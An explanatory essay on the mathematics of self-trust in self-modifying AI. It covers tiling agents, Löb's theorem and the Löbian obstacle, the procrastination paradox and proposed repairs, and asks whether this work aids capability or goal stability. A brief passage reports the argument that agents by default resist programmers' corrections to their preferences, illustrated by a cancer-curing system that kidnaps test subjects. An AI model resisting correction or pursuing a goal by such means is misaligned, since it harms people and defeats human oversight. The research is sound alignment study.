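# Whether the mathematics of self-trust and self-modification helps build capable AI or mainly helps keep goals stable

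## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

A self-modifying program can change its own code. Since 2013, a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists has studied when such a program could have good reason to rely on the version of itself that a change would produce. Many of them have been connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. People who know the theorems from this work disagree about their use. The theorems might help engineers build more capable AI systems, help keep a system's goals the same while the system changes, do both, or do neither.

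A delivery company might use a program to plan its routes. The program's goal is to get as many parcels as possible to the right door on time, and it may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that holds the goal. Suppose it produces a candidate replacement with a much better method of searching for routes. It can test the candidate on last month's deliveries, but it cannot work out what the candidate would do on every future day, because it cannot find those better routes itself. Yet once the candidate is running, it makes all later decisions, including those about further rewrites. If an error in the new code counts a parcel as delivered as soon as the driver scans it, the error may pass into every later version.

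The route planner is an *agent*, a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. The candidate is a *successor*, a new agent or a changed version of the same agent that the present agent can choose to create. *Self-modification* is any change an agent makes to its own program, including the part that holds its goal. Words like "trust" and "approve" are shorthand here. An agent approves a successor when it runs the step that installs it. An agent has *self-trust* when it accepts as true, or likely true, whatever it or a successor reasoning in the same way concludes.

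People already face a version of the planner's problem. Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them good grounds to believe that its moves would aim at winning. *Vingean reflection* means relying, with good reason, on a successor whose particular actions nobody can predict. It is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for humans to foresee what a smarter agent will do. Unlike Deep Blue's programmers, the route planner has to judge something that reasons much as it does, and that problem involves mathematical logic.

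### Where the question arose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did the first work on tiling agents at MIRI, then refined it with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at two workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. A 2013 forum post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, announced a draft of about 20,000 words. The draft describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve similar agents. Such a design is called *tiling* because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

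The work became part of a wider programme on 23 December 2014, when MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* set out three challenges: creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct mistakes in its early versions. The agenda itself, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), puts Vingean reflection under the first challenge, alongside *logical uncertainty*. This is uncertainty about statements whose truth follows from what one knows but would take too much computation to work out. In the paper's example, someone may know every part of an elaborate machine inside a box that drops a ball into one of two chutes, and still not know where the ball will come out.

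The agenda was first titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". MIRI renamed it in 2016 to distinguish this programme from a second one, on machine learning, that it planned to run in parallel. Work on the mathematics of self-trust has continued since. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for tiling results about agents that maximize expected utility, which weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability. They give safety as the purpose.

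Self-improvement has also become a practical aim. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, describe it as a goal that currently excites the field and is "fraught with danger"; they would prefer that humans and AI systems do the research together. By July 2026, companies were raising hundreds of millions for software that optimizes itself, according to Schlak (2026) in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*

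### Proof, consistency and soundness

Much of the early mathematics concerns an agent that installs a successor only if it has proved that doing so meets some standard. Explaining why this causes trouble requires a few terms from logic.

A *formal system* consists of an exact language, a list of starting assumptions (axioms) in that language, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A simple program can check a proof line by line without interpreting the sentences. The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can translate statements about what a computer program will do, and statements about proofs, into statements about whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove things about software and about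 what Peano arithmetic itself proves.

A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. Every sound system is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems on the limits of such systems, and the second matters most here. Let T be a formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write □P for "T proves P", and ⊥ for a plain contradiction such as 0 = 1. The consistency of T is then itself a sentence in T's language:

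Con(T) is the sentence ¬□⊥, "T does not prove a contradiction".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

The theorem also yields a system that is consistent but not sound. Add to Peano arithmetic the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot refute the new axiom. The enlarged system is therefore also consistent, even though the new axiom is false. An agent that relied on this system would conclude that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually find one, when in fact the search would run forever. An agent thus has reason to want a successor whose reasoning is sound, not just consistent.

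Now suppose that T tries to express trust in itself. The natural way is to assert, for every sentence P, that □P → P: if T proves it, it is true. Put ⊥ in place of P. The result is □⊥ → ⊥, which amounts to saying that T does not prove a contradiction, and that is Con(T) again. So if T is consistent, there is at least one instance of "what I prove is true" that T cannot establish. (Löb's theorem, a result of 1955, extends this to every sentence that T does not already prove.)

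This is a problem for self-modification. Soares and Fallenstein describe how one would like an agent to reason: my successor reasons in a way similar to mine, my own reasoning is sound, so my successor's reasoning is sound too. A consistent formal system cannot, in general, take the middle step. The agent's reasoning may still be sound, and an outside observer may still have grounds for relying on it. For example, set theory can prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic, a weaker system, though it cannot prove its own consistency.

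This research models the agent as a prover, though few people expect a real AI system to work that way. MIRI's *New report* (2015) concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends the model as the best then available for reasoning about a successor in abstract terms, in the hope that its insights will carry over to more realistic methods. Soares and Fallenstein add that engineers already use formal logic where they want very high reliability, as with autopilot software, so an agent might do the same for its riskiest decisions. Part of the disagreement is over how much the insights do carry over.

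### Capability, goal stability and good goals

*Capability* is how well a system achieves tasks or goals, whatever they are. *Goal stability* means that the same goal persists through self-modification or succession, whether the goal is good or bad. A *good goal* is one whose pursuit benefits people. Any of these can occur without the other two.

A self-rewriting program could be very capable at trading shares without having a stable goal or one worth having. Suppose it first manipulates prices for its owner. After one rewrite it maximizes the number of trades, and after another it maximizes the balance of an account that nobody uses. Each version is better at pursuing its own target than the previous version was at pursuing its target.

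A system's goal can stay stable even if the goal is bad and the system rarely achieves it. For example, a computer worm built to delete people's photographs and make exact copies of itself would still have the same goal after a thousand generations, even if antivirus software stopped nearly every copy.

An AI system can have a good goal without being capable or keeping that goal stable. For example, a prototype medical adviser might aim at patients' recovery but give poor advice, and its next update might replace that goal with making conversations longer.

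Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent called Emmy who is part of the world she acts on and can therefore alter herself. They ask how she can be sure that she makes only changes that help, and how she can be sure that she will not alter her original goals in ways she would not want. An answer to the first question bears on capability, and an answer to the second bears on goal stability. Neither bears on whether her original goals were good.

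A system with a perfectly stable goal may do great harm. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that is given the task of curing cancer and steals resources and kidnaps people as test subjects. If its goal is stable, each improved version will do the same with better means. Stability could even make the mistake harder to undo, since they argue that agents by default have an incentive to preserve their preferences when these conflict with what the programmers intended. More capability would not fix the goal either. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraception. A system could likewise understand what its makers meant and have no tendency to pursue it.

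### How a theorem can help a builder

The most direct way for the mathematics to help is for builders to use the theorem in the system. The route planner might run a proof checker and install a candidate only if the checker accepts a proof about it. A reader could then find the mathematics in the code.

A theorem can also remove an obstacle without being part of the finished product. Suppose the planner's rule for approving successors rejects every candidate that reasons as the planner does. If a theorem identifies the faulty clause, the engineers can write a better rule and may never need the theorem again. They can similarly learn from an impossibility proof which design to abandon.

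Or the theorem changes how builders think. Soares and Fallenstein take their example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: lay out all possible continuations as a tree and work backwards from the ends. No machine can build the full tree. But people who have the idea of the tree know what a practical chess program approximates, and can give reasons for trusting its shortcuts. (Programmers also went on to write tree search into their chess programs, so a single idea can help in more than one way.)

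Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that defenders of the wider MIRI programme had been making four distinct arguments, which critics and supporters often conflated. All four concern only safety. "Incidental utility" is the claim that the research improves understanding of some relevant topics, which doesn't imply that it matters more than other work. "Deconfusion" is the claim that people must become less confused about agency before they can hope to make advanced systems safe, and an imprecise theory might be enough for that. "Precise specification" requires a theory exact enough to build some advanced agent from the ground up. "Prediction" requires a theory that roughly predicts what any agent will do, including one that somebody else has trained by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim write P(x) for "we can understand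 and predict agent x in a satisfying way". Precise specification needs this to be true of at least one agent, ∃x P(x), while prediction needs it to be true of every agent, ∀x P(x).

The distinction matters for self-trust because a result could clear up a confusion without showing how to build a system, or it could do neither. Rice and Manheim point out that a chain of reasoning from theory to working system gets weaker with every assumption it needs, and applying theorems about idealized provers to a commercial AI system requires several.

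A theorem that helps may still make little difference if the same help would have arrived without it. If Shannon had not written about chess, somebody else would probably have described the game tree before long, in which case his contribution was the time he saved. Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics with this in mind. They call program verification, the use of proofs to show that software meets its specification, absolutely crucial for extremely reliable programs, but they left it out of the agenda mainly because an active community was already working on it. They wanted problems that ordinary AI research might not solve. Judging a result therefore requires finding out both whether it helped and whether ordinary progress would have supplied the help anyway.

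### The possible answers

One answer is that the results mainly serve goal stability, since they concern how an agent can change while its goal stays the same. MIRI's argument for the work is closest to this answer, though MIRI grants in its agenda that progress on the topics it covers might make intelligent systems easier to design in general. Another answer is that the results mainly serve capability. Soares and Fallenstein report that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like generic AI theory with no special connection to safety.

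Someone who answers "both" has to say in what proportion and account for *leakage*, the progress in general capability that safety research causes as a side effect. Someone who answers "neither" may think that theorems about ideal reasoners do not apply to the systems people build, or that anything useful in them would have been discovered anyway. An early commenter on the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful safety theory before the capability it was meant for, and thought that the two "must co-evolve". The answer may also differ between theorems, and a result that has not helped anyone yet could still do so later.

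The question is hard partly because the same theorem can look like a gain in capability or in goal stability, depending on what the builders would have done without it. Suppose a new result lets the route planner approve exactly those successors that share its goal. If the company had previously forbidden all rewrites, the planner's goal was already safe from change, so the theorem adds capability. If the company had been letting the planner install any rewrite that scored well on last month's deliveries, the planner was already improving, so the theorem adds goal stability.

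## Why an agent that acts only on proof cannot approve an equal successor

Suppose the delivery company wants no risk from rewrites, so it lets its route planner install a replacement only after the planner has proved, in some formal system T, that the replacement will achieve the goal. If T is consistent, this planner cannot in general approve a replacement that follows the same rule, including an exact copy of itself. The reason is Löb's theorem.

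### Löb's theorem

Gödel had built a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Leon Henkin, another logician, later asked about sentences that assert the opposite, namely that they are provable. Löb's answer covers far more than those sentences. Take any formal system T that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, and any sentence P in its language, with □P again short for "T proves P". Then:

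If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for those sentences P that it proves anyway. For example, nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians would still accept that if Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But Peano arithmetic can prove that conditional only if it also proves the conjecture.

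The proof of Löb's theorem rests on three facts about provability, which logicians call the provability conditions:

- *Necessitation*: if T proves A, then T proves □A. A program can check a proof line by line, and T is strong enough to reproduce the check.
- *Distribution*: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone who has a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A can join them into a proof of B, and T can show that this always works.
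- *Introspection*: T proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation once more, except that T now proves it as a general fact about T.

The derivation also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's translation of sentences into numbers lets logicians construct, for any sentence P, a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". The table slightly shortens the twelve-line derivation in Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024). T proves every sentence in the middle column.

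| Line | Sentence | What the line does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | States what L means: L holds exactly when a proof of L would bring P with it. |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Takes the left-to-right half of line 1 and notes, by necessitation, that T proves it. |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Uses distribution: if T proves L, T also proves what L asserts. |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Uses distribution again, on the conditional inside line 3. |
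| 5 | □L → □□L | Uses introspection: if T proves L, T proves that it does. |
| 6 | □L → □P | Combines lines 4 and 5: a proof of L would yield a proof of P. |
| 7 | □P → P | Brings in the assumption of the theorem. |
| 8 | □L → P | Combines lines 6 and 7: a proof of L would make P true. |
| 9 | L | Observes that line 8 is exactly what L asserts, so by line 1 L holds. |
| 10 | □L | Notes, by necessitation, that T has just proved L. |
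| 11 | P | Combines lines 8 and 10. |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every P. The assumption is first used at line 7, and four lines later P is a theorem. If L used "true" in place of "provable", line 7 would be "if P is true, then P", which is undeniable, and the same steps would prove any sentence. This version is Curry's paradox. The paradox doesn't arise with "provable" because line 7 is then "if P is provable, then P", a real assumption that T usually cannot prove.

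Löb's theorem can lead a program to a bad decision even when no successor is involved. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the ten unless it finds a proof that the five brings more. Let P be the sentence "if the program takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing". Suppose T proves P. Then the program finds the proof and takes the five. The claim about the ten is then true, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is always true. So if T proves P, P is true. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T then proves P, and the program takes the five if it searches for long enough.

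### A successor with the same rule

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents applies the theorem to self-modification. In simplified form, their agent has a goal G and takes an action only after proving in T that the action leads to G. For the route planner, G might be "every parcel reaches the right door on time". G(b) stands for the sentence "action b leads to G".

Installing a successor is itself an action, so the planner may take it only after T has proved that it leads to G. Say the candidate follows the same rule with the same T, but has a much better method of searching for routes. The planner reads the candidate's code and finds the part that blocks every action without a valid proof. From this T can prove:

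For every b, if the successor takes b, then □G(b).

But the planner needs something else:

For every b, if the successor takes b, then G(b).

To get from the successor's proof of G(b) to G(b) itself, the agent needs □G(b) → G(b). It needs this for every action b because it cannot tell which one the successor will take.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □G(b) → G(b) for every action b, then T proves G(b) for every b. T would then prove that leaving all the parcels at the depot gets every parcel to the right door on time. It would prove the same of installing the faulty program that counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans it. The planner would therefore accept whichever action its search tried first. If T can also prove that parcels left at the depot do not arrive, T is inconsistent.

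So an agent with a consistent and sensible T lacks the step it needs and rejects the candidate. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, is that an agent that acts only on proof cannot give general approval to successors that use the same proof system.

Gödel's theorem alone rules out self-trust only for a contradiction, which would leave the planner free to trust T about parcels. Löb's theorem limits that trust too, because it applies to each sentence individually. T can prove "if T proves this sentence, then it is true" only for sentences about parcels that T already proves.

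A successor is no easier to approve if its system, T′, is stronger, proving everything T proves and more. If T could prove that whatever T′ proves about parcels is true, it could prove the same of its own theorems about parcels, since T′ proves those too. Löb's theorem would then apply to T as before.

### Comparing a change with a safe default

No planner can prove that every parcel will arrive, so requiring proof of success may seem too strict. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent with a milder standard. The agent can be uncertain about the world, and an action needs only to have at least as much expected utility as a default, such as doing nothing.

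Their design has two parts. A *suggester*, which may be clever but nobody fully trusts, proposes an action together with a proof in T that the action is at least as good as the default. A *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes T's theorems will therefore believe that the agent is safe, in the sense that it does at least as well as the default.

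Fallenstein and Soares then ask whether the agent can use the same argument to justify a successor of the same design. It can if T proves that the proposed action hands control to the successor, that the successor's default is at least as good as the old one, and that whatever the successor's system proves about the expected utility of actions is true. An agent might well establish the first two by studying the code and the world. The third is a matter of pure logic, and that requirement fails when the successor's system is T. If T proved it, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, or, as Fallenstein and Soares put it, that the new default is the worst of all possible policies.

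The obstacle comes back whenever an agent has to prove that another program's proofs are reliable. The result is useful because it shows that neither uncertainty about traffic and weather nor the demand for certain success causes the problem.

Fallenstein and Soares apply the same reasoning to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on. A Gödel machine faces the obstacle directly when it tries to justify turning into another Gödel machine with the same theory. It also has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a proof for any action, including the best one. The machine cannot prove its theory consistent, so it cannot rule this out. They conclude that their method of justifying rewrites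 does not carry over to Gödel machines. This does not prove that no Gödel machine could ever rewrite itself, since some rewrites might be justified in another way.

### A chain of weaker and weaker theories

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own soundness, but a stronger system can still prove a weaker one sound. The simplest way around the obstacle may therefore be for an agent to approve successors that use a weaker proof system than its own.

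Let T₀ be a system such as Peano arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ is T₁ plus axioms stating that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. Each system after T₀ proves that the one directly below it is sound, but none proves itself sound.

Suppose the route planner starts with T₅ and considers a successor that uses T₄. From the successor's code, T₅ can prove that the successor takes b only if T₄ proves G(b). One of T₅'s added axioms is that if T₄ proves G(b), then G(b). T₅ can therefore prove that if the successor takes b, then G(b), so the planner can install the successor. The planner doesn't need to look further ahead, because if the successor later installs a program that uses T₃, that is also an action that T₄ has proved leads to G.

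| Generation | System it uses | Systems it can prove sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original planner | T₅ | T₄ and below |
| 1st successor | T₄ | T₃ and below |
| 2nd successor | T₃ | T₂ and below |
| 3rd successor | T₂ | T₁ and below |
| 4th successor | T₁ | T₀ |
| 5th successor | T₀ | None in the chain |

The fifth successor cannot use this method to approve a successor of its own. Fallenstein and Soares work through the case that starts at T₇ and allows seven rewrites, and they do not consider the method a "particularly satisfactory" solution.

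Each generation also loses some theorems. One example comes from the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that keeps growing new ones. The player eventually wins, whatever the order of the cuts. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, it can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not the general statement about all heights. T₁ can prove the general statement because it can prove that T₀ has a proof for each height and that whatever T₀ proves is true. A program that steps down from T₁ to T₀ therefore loses the general result.

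The weakening may matter little in practice. It affects which theorems are provable in principle, and a parcel company is unlikely to need the theorem about hydras. It doesn't limit speed or ingenuity, so the planner's successor at T₄ may be far better at finding routes than the planner was at T₅. If "capability" means the ability to achieve tasks, the programs can become more capable all the way down the chain.

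The limit on generations is also less of a problem than it looks. Nothing stops an engineer from starting at level one billion. At one rewrite a day, that would last for about 2.7 million years. If the agent counts every millisecond of continued running as a new choice of successor, a billion levels last less than twelve days, but a longer number is cheap to write down. (Starting at an infinite level doesn't remove the limit. A system can vouch for T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest at once, but a successor inside that chain has to use one of them in particular, and the countdown starts from there.)

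The better objection is that the chain avoids the obstacle only by limiting each agent to approving agents below its own level. Two planners in neighbouring cities, both at level five, could not use it to justify handing decisions to each other. A planner also could not use it to justify a successor that has learned stronger mathematics.

### The button that never gets pressed

Because each agent in the chain can approve only a weaker successor, one might try to let agents rely on their successors more freely. The *procrastination paradox* shows what can go wrong. Yudkowsky described it in a technical report of that name, which MIRI announced in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) after a workshop that December.

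A program has the goal that somebody press a certain button at least once, no matter when. Each day the program either presses the button or waits, and if it waits, it faces the same choice the next day with the same code. It waits only if T proves that waiting leads to the goal, and otherwise it presses. Suppose T has an axiom stating that whatever T proves about the button is true.

On Monday the program searches for a proof that it may wait, and finds this one:

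1. Suppose the program waits today. Tomorrow it will either press the button or wait again.
2. If it presses, the goal is achieved.
3. If it waits, T must have proved that waiting tomorrow leads to the goal.
4. Whatever T proves about the button is true, so in that case too the goal is achieved.
5. Waiting today therefore leads to the goal.

So the program waits. On Tuesday it finds the same proof and waits again. It does the same every day after that, so it never presses the button.

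The problem is step 4. Each day's proof relies on the next day's, and the button is never pressed. A person in the program's position would see at once that the only way to get the job done is to press it.

The paradox arises with a single system T, but it also arises where Löb's theorem does not apply. This happens if the program uses a different system each day, and each system proves the next day's system sound, without end. No system then proves its own soundness. The argument for waiting still works every day, though, so each system proves that somebody will press the button, and nobody does. Such systems can even be consistent, because on any given day "nobody has pressed the button so far" does not contradict "somebody will press it later". Consistency without soundness does real damage here, because no amount of waiting ever exposes the false belief.

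If T is ordinary set theory, the program correctly presses the button on Monday. Set theory does not prove its own soundness, so step 4 fails and the program finds no proof that it may wait. The missing soundness proof stops an agent from approving a harmless successor, but it also stops the agent from leaving its work to successors for ever. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox, and they conclude that a good repair of the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Researchers have since tried several repairs.

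In the button example, the program's goal never changes. Its code is the same on day one thousand as on day one, and still calls for somebody to press the button. In the terms of the earlier section, the goal is perfectly stable but the program has no capability, because it never does the one thing it was for. In the depot example, T approves any action, including installing a program with another goal. Misplaced self-trust can therefore damage either capability or goal stability, depending on how it goes wrong.

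The paradox needs unlimited time, which is why some readers have found it hard to take seriously, and a deadline does remove it. If somebody has to press the button by Friday, the program can wait until Friday but must press it then, because there is no later day to rely on. If an earlier press counts for more under the goal, the program presses at once. Real tasks usually have deadlines, or at least lose some value when delayed. But a deadline doesn't get around Löb's theorem. If T proves that its own proofs about parcels due on Friday are sound, it also proves that parcels left at the depot will arrive by Friday. And if, without a deadline, a system proves that somebody will press the button when nobody ever will, it has proved something false, which is a reason to doubt its other theorems about what successors will do.

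### What the obstacle forbids and what it allows

The obstacle is only that an agent working inside a consistent system T cannot prove in advance that everything a successor might prove about its goal, in T or in a stronger system, will be true. The successor may still be perfectly safe.

An agent can also rely on any proof it has seen. Once T contains a proof of G(b), G(b) is a theorem of T, and the agent needs no separate assumption that T's proofs can be trusted. A planner could therefore keep its proof checker fixed and require a proof for every change to the rest of its code. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes something similar for programs that inspect and modify themselves, requiring a proof with each modification so that programmers can establish properties of the system even though it changes. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the checker examines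 each proof as it arrives.

A proof about one specific successor may also avoid the obstacle. Suppose a candidate differs from the present planner only in having a faster sorting routine, and T proves that the old and new routines always return the same lists. If a successor only has to be at least as good as carrying on, and a faster answer never does harm, the planner can approve the candidate without considering whether T is sound. The difficulty returns when a change replaces the checker, or when the agent has to hand over decisions that nobody has yet written proofs for. How often a real system would face either situation is an empirical question.

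Löb's theorem doesn't limit what the company can learn from testing. If the candidate handled last month's deliveries well, that is evidence about how it will handle next month's. Statistical confidence also avoids the derivation in the table, because distribution fails when □A means "A is at least 99% likely". If A and "if A then B" are each 99% likely, B may be only 98% likely, which is below the threshold, so lines 3 and 4 no longer follow.

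Other replacements for proof do satisfy the conditions. Ahrenbach reads □ as "the agent knows" and points out that a standard logic of knowledge contains necessitation, distribution and introspection. It also has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the logic allows self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. In a standard logic of belief, the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction similarly leads to the agent believing one.

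The weak point in this argument is the step that adds self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach defends it by arguing that people understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", and that logicians already allow self-reference when they define common knowledge ("P, and everybody knows this sentence"). The comparison with common knowledge gives limited support, because the Löb sentence refers to itself in the "if" part of a conditional and the definition of common knowledge does not. A logic can allow one kind of self-reference without the other. The appeal to what people can understand is stronger, but these logics assume that people know every consequence of what they know, and real people do not.

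Fallenstein and Soares expect some version of the problem to survive outside formal proof. They point to a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the obstacle, but runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. They note that the argument for waiting requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, wherever that trust comes from. This one example doesn't show that every statistical method will fail in the same way. But testing would not easily catch this fault. If a company ran the button program for thirty days, it would find that the program had not pressed the button yet, which the program's goal allows.

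## Attempts to restore self-trust

To repair the Löbian obstacle, a method must let an agent approve successors that reason as well as it does, without letting it approve everything. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes this aim as reasoning about successors without "collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism". Some repairs keep formal proof but change what the agent has to prove, while the rest replace proof with probabilities.

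### A number with no fixed value

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper contains two constructions in which each agent can justify the next and none falls below a fixed strength. One is *parametric polymorphism*, an idea of Benja Fallenstein's. In simplified form, it adds to T a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) for a whole number, and no axiom fixes its value. It also adds the following axiom for every statement φ, where T now means the enlarged system:

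If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Suppose the route planner takes an action only after T has proved the action safe for the next κ days, where "safe" means that no parcel goes missing. A candidate successor follows the same rule with the same T. The planner can now reason as follows:

1. If the candidate takes action b, T has proved that b is safe for κ days.
2. By the new axiom, if κ is above zero, b is safe for κ − 1 days.
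3. Installing the candidate takes one day, and no parcel goes missing on that day.
4. One safe day followed by κ − 1 safe days makes κ safe days.
5. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove, because nothing can go missing in zero days.

So T proves that installing the candidate is safe for κ days, and the planner may install it. The candidate can justify its own successor in the same way. Each agent uses the same T, so the theories don't get weaker the way they do in the chain from T₅ down to T₀.

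Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the axiom never allows the inference from "T proves φ(κ)" to φ(κ). For a sentence that does not mention κ, such as 0 = 1, the axiom gives only "if κ > 0, T is consistent". A consistent T therefore cannot prove κ > 0, since it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

An outside observer can check that T's theorems hold for every κ, provided that T's other axioms are true. If κ is 0, the new axiom requires nothing, so the theorems hold for 0. The new axiom is therefore true for κ = 1, so the theorems hold for 1 too, and so on. The planner is thus safe for any number of days, though it cannot prove this general statement itself.

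The procrastination paradox doesn't come back either. If the goal is that somebody presses the button within κ days, then for κ = 0 somebody has to press it today, so step 5 fails and the program finds no proof that it may wait. However, the goal has to make sense over a limited number of days. The planner also still has to find its proofs, and there is no general limit on how long that can take.

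### Acting on a warrant

The mathematician Nik Weaver thought that both constructions in the tiling paper had "a nonstandard flavor" that was probably unavoidable, and he offered his own repair in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). The paper starts from simpler cases in which an agent wants to act on a proof that it has not itself checked.

In a 2014 MIRI interview, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver gives the example of an agent that wants to build a spaceship, but only after proving that it will not blow up. A program that has been proved correct reports that it has found such a proof. If the agent is limited to one formal system, it now knows that a proof exists, but it cannot conclude that the ship is safe until it has checked the proof line by line.

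Letting the agent act whenever it knows that a proof of safety exists would still not be enough in some cases. Suppose it can show that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem about prime numbers) is true, and that a proof of the ship's safety exists if the hypothesis is false. The agent then knows that either the ship is safe or a proof of its safety exists. It doesn't know which, so it still isn't allowed to build.

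Weaver adds a predicate W, where W(A) means that A is *assertible*, i.e. that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. One axiom states that A implies W(A), but no axiom states the converse. Another axiom states that all the system's main axioms are assertible. From these and a few rules for "and", "or", "if" and "for all", the system proves that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver then tells agents to accept W(A) as permission for anything that A would permit. In the spaceship case, both alternatives lead to W("the ship is safe"), so the agent may build.

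This amount of self-trust doesn't lead to a contradiction because the system can't infer a sentence A from W(A), the statement that A is assertible. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. If the system could also infer L from W(L), then W(L) would have to be false too. But L is the denial of W(L), so L would be true, which is a contradiction. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain W, so an agent cannot assume that each sentence is either assertible or not.

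The missing step is also the proposal's weakness, because the agent can show that "the ship is safe" is assertible but not that the ship is safe. Weaver partly makes up for this by proving, from outside the system, that if the base system is sound, the extended system never proves any of W(A), W(W(A)), and so on for a false sentence A of arithmetic. Consistency of the base system isn't enough for this result. If the base system is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the extended system proves W(0 = 1).

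General permission for a successor is harder to get. An agent that accepts nine W's in front of a sentence can approve a successor that accepts eight, because whatever the successor proves is itself assertible, which adds one W. That successor can approve one that accepts seven, so the number again falls by one with each successor.

Weaver makes the chain endless by starting from a *nonstandard number*, which obeys the axioms of arithmetic but is larger than every ordinary number. One can subtract 1 from it forever without reaching zero. By the time of the interview, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had proved a theorem that, according to Weaver, made his suspicion about nonstandard solutions precise. He told MIRI that "something essential is missing" from the description of the problem. He also suggested in his paper that the second agent could be allowed only to prove theorems,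 not to act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

### Changing the logic of knowledge, or stepping outside it

Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics. Both drop introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. In one, an agent that believes a statement cannot also believe that it doesn't know the statement. The other is weaker and only rules out the agent knowing that it doesn't know the statement. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger rule, that agents believe they know whatever they believe, because it would bring introspection back for belief. He gives small models in which the remaining axioms hold and Löb's theorem fails.

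These logics block Löb's theorem but are still inconsistent. They keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that an agent knows whatever the logic proves. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent does not know D, which is D itself. By the rule, the agent then knows D, which is a contradiction.

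1. Suppose the agent knows D. Then D is true, so the agent does not know D. The supposition contradicts itself.
2. The agent therefore does not know D.
3. But "the agent does not know D" is just what D means, so the logic has proved D.
4. The agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows D, which contradicts line 2.

In 1963 Richard Montague published an argument of this kind, and it does not use introspection. Ahrenbach's models show that Löb's theorem does not follow from his axioms alone, but his logic becomes inconsistent once it admits self-referring sentences such as D, which he wants it to do. Dropping introspection doesn't help a proof-based agent anyway, because any system strong enough to check its own proofs satisfies introspection.

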